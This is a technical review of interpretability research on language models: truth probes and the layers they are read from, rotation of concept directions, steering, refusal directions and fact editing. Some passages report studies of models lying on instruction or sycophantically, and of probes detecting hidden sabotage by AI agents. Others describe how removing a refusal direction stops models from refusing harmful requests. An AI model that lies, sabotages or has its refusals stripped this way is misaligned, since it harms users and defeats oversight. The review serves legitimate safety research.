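Many researchers have looked for a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. A probe for this truth direction could help catch lies by showing that a model represents a statement as false even while asserting it. Probes need no learned dictionary, so the doubts about sparse autoencoders and transcoders in the last two sections don't apply to them. But what a truth probe detects can differ greatly between layer 7 and layer 16, even when its accuracy on simple facts is nearly perfect at both.

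### Finding a truth direction and choosing a layer

The researcher collects true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan", runs the model on each, and usually records the residual stream at the last token, which can draw on the whole statement. The simplest method is then to subtract one average from the other:

w = μ_true - μ_false

Logistic regression instead fits w so that

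p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(-w·(h - μ)))

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones, where h is the activation vector and μ is the average over the training statements.

Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose the true statements average (1,1) and the false ones (-1,-1), but the first coordinate also varies widely for reasons unrelated to truth. The difference of means weights both coordinates equally, so it includes that noise, while logistic regression puts most of its weight on the second coordinate.

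Researchers also have several ways to choose a layer. According to Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Marks and Tegmark used activation patching, which replaces activations at one place with those from another input to find where this changes the output. Bürger and colleagues chose the layer with the highest value of

R = (||μ_true - μ||² + ||μ_false - μ||²) / (V_true + V_false)

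where V_true and V_false are the variances within each group. A high R means that the groups are far apart compared with their spread. Poulis and colleagues computed R for nine tasks and found that it peaked at different layers for different tasks, so a layer chosen with one set of statements may be a poor choice for another.

### Why an early probe reverses on negated statements

Poulis and colleagues trained a separate logistic regression probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Six of their tasks concern which cities are in which countries, and three concern arithmetic. Most of the results below come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

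Probes trained on plain affirmative statements about cities were nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes tested at the layer they were trained on had an AUC close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10. This is far below chance, and means the probes separated true statements from false ones but ranked nearly all the false ones higher. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same affirmative statements also worked on negated ones.

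Poulis and colleagues say that the early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, meaning whether the sentence contains "not". That can't be quite right, because the first test contains only affirmative statements and the second only negated ones, so a probe that detected only "not" would score about 0.5 on both. A better explanation is that the probes detect whether the city and country match. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain a matching pair, but only the first is true, so a probe that detected matching pairs would score 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones.

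The researchers' own measurements fit this explanation. They follow Bürger and colleagues in describing an activation with two directions, a general truth direction t_G and a polarity-dependent one t_P:

h = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true statement and -1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and -1 for a negated one. The product τp is 1 exactly when the city and country match, so t_P can be read as a direction for matching pairs.

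This formula also shows when a probe should reverse. Among affirmative statements, the true and false averages differ by 2(t_G + t_P), so a difference-of-means probe points along t_G + t_P. Among negated statements, they differ by 2(t_G - t_P). The probe's average reading on true negated statements minus its reading on false ones is therefore

2 (t_G + t_P)·(t_G - t_P) = 2 (||t_G||² - ||t_P||²)

This is negative whenever t_P is longer than t_G. A logistic regression probe may not follow the formula exactly, but it should behave similarly if the noise is about equal in all directions.

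At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of the truth-related variance and t_G only about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16, t_G explained more. So the probe should reverse on negated statements at layer 7, be nearly useless on them around layer 12, and work after that, which roughly matches the results. Bürger and colleagues had studied only layer 12 and concluded that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. Poulis and colleagues argue that this subspace reflects a transition rather than a general property of truth directions. Their evidence is good, but it comes from one narrow subject, and matching a city to a country may be unusually easy in early layers.

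### The best layer depends on the task and the model

Probes can detect the truth of simple facts at much earlier layers than the truth of arithmetic. In the same Llama model, a probe for equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an AUC of about 0.65 at layer 12, where probes for simple facts were already nearly perfect. The arithmetic probe performed well at later layers, and at layer 25 it also averaged 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of statement about cities.

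Counting statements were harder to classify. A probe for statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France" was nearly perfect when the list had two cities, but its AUC fell to about 0.8 with three or more. Poulis and colleagues suggest that with two cities the model can check each one without counting. They did not test whether the models could answer these questions, so the probe might have scored lower because the models couldn't answer them. Statements with more cities are also longer, which might affect the score too.

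Truth directions also depend on the wording around the statement. When the prompt asked "Is the following correct?" and ended with "Answer:", the directions for the simplest facts became almost perpendicular to those found without these additions. When the prompt kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the originals. A frozen probe can therefore fail even at the layer it was trained on if the prompt changes.

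*When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu et al., 2025) found that truth probes were most accurate on simple statements near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and near layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Llama has 32 layers and Gemma has 42, so the peaks are at similar relative depths, 44% and 50%. When the researchers tested the Llama probes on statements with "and" or "or" and on more varied facts, the peak moved to layer 16.

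In every condition, including when the prompt told the model to lie, these probes accurately predicted the "True" or "False" it was told to output. Long and colleagues infer from this that lying leaves the factual signal intact and changes only the later choice of token. The probe results alone can't establish that inference. When a model always lies as instructed, its planned answer is the opposite of the truth, so a newly trained probe could detect either one and be equally accurate.

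Small differences between layers also deserve little weight. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for 201 mathematical concepts by subtracting average activations. In a 64-layer model, the average AUC varied by at most 0.05 from about a quarter of the way through to the second-to-last layer. When Gangloff repeated the search for the best layer on 30 random halves of the texts, layer 24 was best in 10 of them and layer 60 in the other 20.

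### One truth direction or many

A probe that handles negation may still miss other kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on statements whose truth depended on definitions, facts, logic, a work of fiction, or ethics. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of these kinds worked well on the others.

The probes mostly failed on sycophantic lying, with AUCs of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again after adding a biography of an expert who preferred a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the expert's answer. The model might sometimes have been persuaded rather than lying, since it switched more often when it was less confident. But the results were similar when the researchers kept only questions it had first answered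 correctly, or only those it had answered fairly confidently.

The probes also failed when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the instruction and counted as the lie. A probe trained on this data had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary truth, which means it was partly reversed, like the early probes on negation. But one probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single kind of statement may not find the general ones.

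Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using seven datasets of general knowledge, biology, reading comprehension and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar datasets, such as two general knowledge sets, but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probe vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Neither training on the other six datasets nor combining their six probe vectors in the best possible proportions made probes transfer reliably.

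The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on all seven datasets, including the one being tested, it did only slightly worse than a probe trained on that dataset alone. In both studies, a single direction can cover several kinds of falsehood it was trained on but may miss a new one. Ying and colleagues also chose layer 33 of 80 because probes there transferred best between their main kinds of truth, which favours generality, while Azizian and colleagues used the last layer and the layer at 75% depth. The labels differ too, since one study labels whether a statement is false and the other labels whether the model is about to make a mistake.

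"Orthogonal" is also a strong word for cosines just below 0.5. In the 3,584 dimensions of Azizian and colleagues' main model, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in size. And the ordinary cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes agree, as Ying and colleagues show by comparing it with a weighted version:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A'Σw_B / √((w_A'Σw_A)(w_B'Σw_B))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so directions in which the activations barely vary have little effect on cos_Σ. cos_Σ equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The probes (1,3) and (1,-3) have an ordinary cosine of -0.8, but their cos_Σ is (100 - 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, so they rank most inputs similarly.

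Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is not very surprising, since two probes whose scores are highly correlated should perform alike. Still, the result means that a low ordinary cosine between two truth probes is weak evidence that they disagree, whether the probes come from two tasks or two layers. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured directly are much stronger evidence of disagreement.

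### How far concept directions turn with depth

All these studies refitted their probes at each layer. A probe trained at layer 12 and applied unchanged at layer 18 has the further problem that the direction it detects may have rotated between those layers, as the directions of dictionary features often do.

Poulis and colleagues found that for simple facts, truth probes from different early layers pointed in different directions, while those from late layers were more alike. The late probes were less alike for counting and arithmetic. At least for simple facts, a truth probe is therefore more likely to keep working without retraining when it is moved between two late layers than between two early ones.

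The largest set of measurements, in *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026), covers concepts other than truth. The paper computes a separation score at each layer by taking the distance between the average activations for sentences that express a concept and sentences that don't, then dividing it by the typical spread within the two groups. This score often rises and falls several times with depth. Henry calls the layers around a peak, from one low point to the next, a concept allocation zone. Together, a concept's zones cover the whole model.

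A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), measures how far the difference-of-means direction turns within these zones. It covers 17 concepts, including deception, certainty and sarcasm, in 29 models, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs. The cosine between the directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285 and was below 0.5 in 91.5% of pairs. Much of the turning could happen in one step, as the largest turn between neighbouring layers averaged a cosine of 0.62, or about 52 degrees.

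To test whether the apparent rotation was just estimation error, Henry split the sentences into halves and estimated each direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models. But Henry ran this check at the peak layer, where a concept is easiest to measure, whereas a zone starts at a low point, where the estimate is noisier. Some of the apparent rotation is probably noise, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.970 and 0.285.

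The 0.285 also depends on where the zones begin and end, because wider zones leave more room for turning. Averaging over individual zones, instead of first averaging within each concept-model pair, raises it to 0.342. Neither figure is the expected loss from moving a probe a few layers. Directions also keep turning somewhat after a zone ends. Where there was a further layer to compare, the cosine between the direction at the end of the zone and the direction one layer later averaged 0.828, or about 34 degrees.

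### What a cosine of 0.285 implies for accuracy

The old and new directions are clearly related, even though the angle between them is about 73 degrees. Their cosine of 0.285 is about 18 times the typical size of the cosine between two random directions in a model with 4,096 dimensions.

What happens to a frozen probe depends on the noise. Suppose that at the later layer the true and false averages are a distance D apart, and that the activations vary around them with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, following a normal distribution. The best probe points along the line between the averages, and its AUC is Φ(D/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. A frozen probe at an angle of 73 degrees sees only 0.285 of the distance but the same amount of noise, so its AUC is

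Φ(0.285 D/(σ√2))

The frozen probe has an AUC of about 0.75 when the new probe would have 0.99, and about 0.68 when the new probe would have 0.95.

Real activations don't vary equally in all directions, so the result could be much better or worse. If the activations hardly vary along the part of the old direction that is perpendicular to the new one, the frozen probe will rank the statements almost as well as a new probe. If they vary a lot along that part for unrelated reasons, the frozen probe's AUC will be close to 0.5. Henry ignores the sign of the cosine and counts a complete reversal as no rotation, so the AUC could also fall below 0.5.

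A frozen probe with a good AUC may still need a new cut-off, and the cosine doesn't measure how well a refitted probe would do.

### Directions turn together

Many concepts seem to share much of this rotation. In the four models Gangloff studied, a mathematical concept's vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88–0.90, which faded over about 10 or 11 layers. Vectors that represent no concept, built from random mixtures of the texts, rotated at the same rate. This suggests the rotation is a general property of the residual stream.

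The relations between concepts changed much less across layers. Gangloff tabulated the similarity between every pair of concepts at each layer, and the tables for different layers correlated at 0.98–0.99. If the vectors for groups and rings are similar at one layer, they are probably similar at another, even though both have moved. Rotating all the vectors together would produce this result.

Gangloff tested this by fitting one rotation-like map between two layers on 75% of the concepts and using it to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had cosines of 0.79–0.91 with the real ones, compared with 0.58–0.79 for the source layer's unchanged vectors. Gangloff warns that using the same texts at every layer may inflate both this result and the correlation between the tables, because chance features of the texts carry over between layers.

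Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, found that directions related to risk-taking drifted faster across layers in four models. A direction's cosine with its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and eight layers away it was near the level of random directions. Only the direction built from the model's own responses in a risk-seeking persona drifted more slowly, with a cosine of 0.4–0.5 after 14 to 16 layers. The pattern of which directions resembled one another was still visible at every depth. Averaging each direction over layers before comparing them nearly erased this pattern and changed the cosines by a factor of about eight.

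*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) points out that *tuned lens* translators, described in the first section, need a separate matrix for each layer for the same reason. A shared map might also allow a compromise between the frozen and refit tests, in which a researcher fits a map from layer 12 to layer 18 on other concepts and uses it to move an old truth probe, without collecting new labelled statements. Gangloff's results make this plausible, but they are cosines for mathematical concepts, so the moved probe would still need an accuracy test.

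### Combining several layers

If the direction changes between layers and no layer is best for everything, it makes sense to read several layers at once. The simplest method is to train a probe at each layer and average their scores. Each probe reads only its own layer, so the direction can differ from one layer to the next.

How much this helps depends on whether the probes make different mistakes. Suppose k probes are equally good and the noise in any two of them has correlation ρ. Averaging multiplies the ratio of signal to noise by

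√(k / (1 + (k - 1)ρ))

With six probes whose noise is uncorrelated, the ratio rises by a factor of 2.4. But layers share a residual stream, so their noise is likely correlated. If the correlation is 0.8, the factor is only 1.1, which raises an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.96.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained lie detectors on about 153,000 transcripts. The detectors read six layers spread evenly from 30% to 90% of each model's depth. One design averages per-layer linear probes, leaving out layers where the probe fits its training data poorly. The most flexible design is a small transformer that attends across both tokens and layers. The strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987 at detecting hidden sabotage by AI agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks, slightly above the 0.977 of the best monitor that read only the agents' actions. Multi-layer probes can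 therefore work very well in a difficult setting, but it is unclear how much the extra layers contributed, because the large training set and, in the flexible design, the extra tokens could also explain the result.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) describes another probe design, a classifier that reads what each of six middle-to-late layers adds to the residual stream instead of the stream itself. The method rescales each addition to the same length, since the stream grows with depth, and keeps the layers separate in the input so that the classifier can treat them differently. When the layer was not fixed in advance, the layers selected for the single-layer comparison probes were 13 to 16 of 32.

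Some evidence also weighs against searching for one special layer. Henry deleted directions taken just after each zone and, separately, directions taken at its peak, then measured how much of the concept's separation remained at the last layer. The later directions did better in 69.2% of the 493 pairs. But they did better than directions from other layers at a similar depth only 53.3% of the time, which is consistent with chance. Later deletions also leave the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept, so even the first result may be weak evidence of which layer is best for reading.

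Using more layers doesn't remove the need for varied training data. Azizian and colleagues cite a study by Beigi and colleagues in which a detector that used all of a model's hidden states still did significantly worse on unfamiliar data. Adding early layers could even make results worse. If probes were trained only on affirmative statements and averaged over layers 4 to 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, the early-layer probes would push the score the wrong way on every negated statement.

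## Steering refusal and editing facts at different depths

A truth probe that works at layer 16 doesn't show that changing the activations there would change the model's answers, because reading and changing depend on different parts of the model. Let B be a measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds of a refusal, and suppose a researcher adds αv to the activations h at some layer. For a small push,

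change in B ≈ α g·v

where g is the gradient of B, which lists how much B changes when each coordinate of h increases slightly. Whether a probe can separate two kinds of input depends on the activations, which the earlier layers produce. The gradient depends on what the later layers do with those activations. If they make no use of v, then g·v is zero and steering along v has no effect, however accurate the probe.

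### The refusal direction

The best-known steering result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They compared average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at every layer to get candidate directions, then selected one per model by its measured effect on refusal. Removing this direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

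The selected layer was anywhere from 26% to 78% of the way through the model, with a median of 56%. In the three Llama-2 models, it was at 26%, 44% and 65%. Neither the model's family nor relative depth would have predicted the choice, although other layers may have done almost as well. The researchers excluded the last fifth of each model from the search because they wanted a more abstract direction, and one found there might only represent the words that begin a refusal, such as "I".

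These results are limited evidence about depth, even though the direction came from a single layer. Arditi and colleagues added the direction only at that layer but removed it at all layers at once, so the removal test shows that the direction matters somewhere in the model but not where. They also accept that the direction may represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

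Later studies complicate the idea of a single direction. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two of them. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the instruction and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. Under some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), a model may fail to refuse a request that it still represents as harmful. A probe that detects harmfulness perfectly could therefore be poor at predicting what the model will do.

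*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions clearly differed, yet steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This is possible under the gradient formula. If the gradient g is (1,0), the directions (0.6,0.8) and (0.6,-0.8) have a cosine of -0.28 with each other, but a small push of the same size along either changes the behaviour by the same amount. The angle between two steering directions therefore doesn't reliably show whether their effects differ.

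How distinct two kinds of refusal are may also depend on the layer. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 sets of closely matched prompts to compare refusals due to missing knowledge with refusals due to safety. The two refusal directions were most similar between 25% and 50% of the way through the models, where their cosine similarity reached 0.70–0.79. Steering along either direction at the layer where they were most similar generally increased refusal of harmless prompts, strongly in Llama and less in Gemma. A direction specific to knowledge refusals clearly separated the two kinds only in the final layers. The researchers conclude that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies the reason.

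The late separation may partly reflect scale. Son and colleagues measured it with unnormalised differences, and activation vectors grow with depth, so the same relative difference would look larger in later layers. Their probes also suggest that safety and knowledge refusals differ earlier. Probes trained on safety refusals were 80–86% accurate on knowledge refusals, but probes trained on knowledge refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety refusals, and this gap was already present in early layers.

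Researchers still choose the steering layer by search. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) tried every second layer between 25% and 80% of depth for five steering methods and kept the setting that performed best on validation data. Refusal responded more than the other behaviours they steered, but steering it often changed other behaviours, including judgements about everyday morality, which shifted by up to 26%. Because of these side effects, the layer that works best for the target behaviour may not be the best choice overall.

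### Predicting where steering works

Billa looked for a way to predict the right layer without a search. The main measure, A_lin, is the share of prompts for which the logit lens at a given layer ranks the correct next token first. A second measure, A_mlp, is the same share after a small trained network corrects the activation vector, so it can detect information not yet in the form the unembedding reads.

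The two measures define three regimes. When both are low, the model doesn't yet represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method should work. When A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the information is present but not aligned with the output, and steering by adding a difference of means should fail. When A_lin is high, that method should work.

The clearest example is Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Billa tested prompts about arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies. A_lin was zero for all five up to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," had an A_mlp of 0.91 as early as layer 5. But steering sequence prompts towards the answer "November" had no effect at layer 13, and raised the word's probability by 0.35 at layer 24. In another test, steering towards Paris at layer 22 made the model place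 Big Ben in Paris, while the same intervention at layer 13 left the text unchanged.

According to the paper's tables, A_mlp can exceed 0.7 at layer 15 only for sequences, geography and arithmetic, not for all five kinds of prompt as Billa writes. For word forms and analogies, A_mlp first passes 0.5 at layers 19 and 20 and never reaches 0.7. These two belong in the first regime at layer 15, so the failure to steer them there is not evidence of a gap between reading and changing.

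The other three are better evidence, though a flexible probe can compute part of the answer itself. At layer 5, the activations record that the last word was "Wednesday". A probe trained on many such prompts could learn that "Thursday" comes next, even if the model had not yet computed this. A high A_mlp would then show only that the activations contain the information needed to compute the answer, not that the model already represents it.

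Tools that were better at reading information from a model's layers were often worse for choosing where to steer. Ordinary linear classifiers scored above 93% at every layer, including the first. Steering at the layer where the classifier scored highest raised the target's probability by only 0.004 for sequences, but by 0.113 for arithmetic, where the best possible increase was 0.130. The tuned lens revealed answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens, but steering at the layer chosen with it gave only 47% of the best effect for sequences, 8% for analogies, and a slightly negative effect for arithmetic.

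### How much the prediction owes to depth

Across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, the rank correlation between A_lin and the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87 for each of the five kinds of prompt. Both quantities rise with depth, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. After controlling for layer number, Billa found a pooled partial correlation of 0.507, which is still highly significant. The partial correlation was also significant for every kind of prompt except geography.

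This control may be too weak because it removes only a linear relation with depth, and these quantities stay at zero for most of the model before jumping. Two unrelated quantities that were zero up to layer 17 and constant afterwards would have a partial correlation of 1. In the same experiments, Billa measured how much small random pushes at each layer disturb the output. For three of the five kinds of prompt, this measure tracked the steering effect more closely than A_lin did, with correlations as strong as -0.99, even though a random push involves no concept.

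Always steering at layer 24 would also have worked well, giving at least 79% of the best possible effect for each kind of prompt and over 90% for all except geography. The layer with the highest A_lin matched or nearly matched the best layer for four of the five kinds of prompt. For geography, A_lin was highest at the last layer, where steering had almost no effect, but excluding that layer in advance fixes the problem. A_lin therefore improves somewhat on the rule "steer near the end", and both work far better than steering at the middle layer for these prompts.

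The stronger correlations are across concepts rather than layers. Billa built 25 families of prompts with two possible answers each, such as Europe and Asia or solid and liquid, and could evaluate steering for 24 of them. Billa gave the families the same format because an earlier comparison of dissimilar tasks had produced a correlation of only 0.18. For each concept, Billa compared the highest A_lin at any layer with the largest steering effect at any layer. The rank correlations were 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

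Depth is less of a problem here, since each concept contributes only its best values. But many concepts have an A_lin near zero and cannot be steered, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B, where only 9 and 12 concepts were left. It stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three models.

A_lin also depends heavily on whether the model knows the answers. On Gemma's five original kinds of prompt, it was between 0.47 and 0.95 where the model answered correctly and at most 0.17 where it answered wrongly. A_lin values from one model predicted steering in another almost as well as the second model's own values did, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.88. So A_lin may partly measure how familiar a concept is to language models in general. It would then still be useful for deciding which concepts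 to steer, but we would learn little from it about a particular layer.

Even a high A_lin does not guarantee that steering will work. For odd and even numbers, A_lin reached 0.27 in Gemma, but steering raised the target's probability by less than 0.01. When Billa applied the unembedding to the steering direction, the target word ranked below 13,000th. The answers were present in the model, but the difference between the average activations did not point towards them.

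### Why refusal responds in the middle

Refusal behaved differently from facts in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers. At the middle layer, the refusal direction separated harmful from harmless prompts with 98.8% accuracy, and steering there changed the model's behaviour. In the first three layers, the accuracy was 65–88%, but steering had no effect or a slightly negative one. Across the eight layers that Billa steered, accuracy correlated with steering effect at 0.945.

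For this test, Billa replaced A_lin with the accuracy of a linear separation, because refusal has no single correct token. But linear classifiers were almost useless for finding the right layer for sequences, so a researcher with a new concept would not know which of the two measures to trust. Eight layers of one small model are also limited evidence.

Billa argues that steering works because the added vector aligns with the output, meaning that the unembedding directly converts it into higher scores for certain tokens. But the vector also changes what later layers compute, and these indirect effects can matter much more. For facts, A_lin was zero through the first 70–80% of the layers in every transformer Billa tested, while Arditi and colleagues induced refusals with directions taken from as early as 26% of the way through a model. Unless the logit lens can detect the words of a refusal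 at much earlier layers than it can detect facts, later layers must be converting the direction into a refusal.

This would also explain why the middle layer is a good default for some behaviours and useless for others. Many later layers can still respond to a sign of harm introduced halfway through the model, but a city's name may have little effect at that depth if the later layers take the answer from elsewhere, such as the token that names the landmark.

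### Clear separation with little control

Models that accept images show the gap between reading activations and changing them more directly. In *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models*, Karamat, Hassan and Chamon (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-4B, whose vision layers process an image before its language model does. They computed the difference between average activations on safe and unsafe inputs, then strengthened or reversed the activations' component along that difference.

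Steering in vision layers 7 to 10 moved the refusal rate for unsafe inputs from its normal 84% to anywhere between 6% and 96%. In layers 18 to 20, the rate stayed between 80% and 84% at every steering strength, even though the direction at layer 20 clearly separated safe from unsafe inputs. Karamat and colleagues conclude that a direction that separates the two kinds of input does not necessarily control refusal.

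Steering the late layers did have some effect, raising refusal of safe inputs from 32% to 66% at the strongest setting. Making all the activations in layers 18 to 22 15% larger, without favoring any direction, raised refusal of unsafe inputs from 72% to 96% and of safe ones from 26% to 91%. These layers clearly influence refusal, but steering along the direction that separates the inputs is a poor way to control it.

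"Control" may also be too strong a word for the early layers. The setting that made the model refuse 96% of unsafe inputs also made it refuse 88% of safe ones, and the setting with 6% refusal of unsafe inputs had 8% refusal of safe ones, so in both cases the model had almost stopped distinguishing between them. A moderate push towards the unsafe side raised refusals, but a much stronger push in the same direction nearly eliminated them, possibly because it damaged the image representation. Random directions of equal strength would be a useful comparison. The researchers also showed the separation at layer 20 on a single summary token, but steering that token and ten others had almost no effect at either depth. Differences between tokens, rather than layers, could therefore explain part of the gap.

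D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found that a direction strongly changed Gemma 3 4B's behaviour at a layer where it barely distinguished safe images from unsafe ones. They used directions computed from text alone to strengthen refusal of unsafe images. This produced the most refusals of unsafe images at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL 8B, layer 19 in InternVL 3.5 8B and layer 31 in Gemma. At layer 10 of Gemma, the same intervention made the model refuse 96.4% of safe images.

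D'Incà and colleagues traced this to a component shared by all images that happens to point along the refusal direction. They estimated the component from randomly coloured images and subtracted it, after which the direction separated safe from unsafe images much better. The text direction had already carried useful information, so the frozen direction's failure on images was not evidence that the model lacked a common representation of harm.

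### Locating and editing facts

Researchers met the same problem earlier when they tried to edit a model's factual associations. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* to find which activations a model uses to recall a fact. They ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. Then they added noise to the tokens of "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They repeated the noisy run while restoring the original activation at one token and one layer. If this brought "Seattle" back, the restored activation must have carried information about the fact.

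As a fraction of the possible recovery,

tracing effect = (p_restored - p_noisy) / (p_original - p_noisy)

where each p is the probability of the correct answer. If noise lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0 and restoring one activation brings it back to 0.46, the effect is 0.5.

Meng and colleagues tested the 48-layer GPT-2 XL on 1,000 facts. Adding noise to the subject's embeddings lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

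To test this, they edited the MLPs. Their method, ROME, treats an MLP's second matrix W as a memory that returns a value when given a key. The key k is the list of neuron activations for the subject, and v is a new value that makes the model give a different answer. The edited matrix is

W_new = W + (v - Wk) (C⁻¹k)' / ((C⁻¹k)'k)

where C describes how keys usually vary and the prime turns a column into a row. Multiplying by k cancels the fraction and leaves W_new k = v, so the subject now retrieves the new value. The matrix C keeps the disturbance to other keys small. In GPT-2 XL, 96.4% of rephrased prompts favoured the new answer after an edit. The edits generalised best at layer 18, close to the peak in tracing, which seemed to confirm that the facts were there.

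Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, pointed out that this compares two averages. If editing works because it changes the place where a fact is stored, a fact that tracing locates at layer 18 should be easier to edit at layer 18 than a fact that tracing locates at layer 3. They tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completes correctly. Many of these facts had their largest tracing effects outside the layers that researchers normally edit.

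The tracing effect barely predicted edit success. The correlation between the two was slightly negative (-0.13) at layer 6, the layer usually edited in GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One reason is that ROME left little variation to explain within a layer, since it achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement on average at every layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used editing methods for which the layer explained far less. Across all of these tests, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. It explained the most when the edit had to restore the right answer to a prompt with a noisy subject, which is nearly the same task as the tracing experiment.

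Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override information from other layers, which ROME's design makes plausible. ROME chooses v by optimising the final answer through all the remaining layers, so at almost any depth it can search for a vector that produces the new answer. A successful edit shows that such a vector exists, but the old fact need not have been stored at that layer. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle layer could store any fact equally well. Hase and colleagues found this conjecture surprising because rearranging layers can badly damage a model, but it is less surprising given Lad and colleagues' later finding that models tolerate swaps of neighbouring middle layers.

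Causal tracing can still be right about where a fact's information travels, but a successful edit doesn't prove where the fact is located. The same objection applies to steering. If adding a direction at layer 12 changes an answer, this shows that the answer can be changed at layer 12, but the model may normally determine it at another layer.

### Self-repair

Failed interventions are ambiguous too, because later layers may compensate for a deletion. Suppose layer 10 adds 2 to the logit for "Seattle". A researcher deletes this contribution, and the logit falls by only 0.5. The later layers, which now receive different inputs, must have added 1.5 more than before:

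change in logit = -2 + 1.5 = -0.5

Researchers call this self-repair. It differs from ordinary redundancy, in which a second copy of the information already exists and doesn't change.

Some self-repair occurs because the model rescales the residual stream before each block and before the unembedding. For example, a vector with two perpendicular parts of length 3 and 4 has a total length of 5. Rescaling the vector to length 1 reduces the second part to 0.8. If a researcher deletes the first part before rescaling, the second part ends up with length 1 instead, which is 25% longer. Any evidence for "Seattle" in the second part then counts for more, although no later layer has computed anything new.

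Later layers can also respond to the change. If layer 15 normally cancels part of what layer 10 writes, it has less to cancel after the deletion. An attention head that usually contributes little may also begin to supply the missing information.

Self-repair makes it hard to compare deletions at different depths. More layers can compensate for an early deletion than for a late one, so early features may look less important than they are. This could explain some of the difference that Cho and colleagues found between early and late deletions in Gemma-2-2B. Arditi and colleagues' removal test avoids the problem by covering every layer, but it doesn't show where in the model the effect arises.

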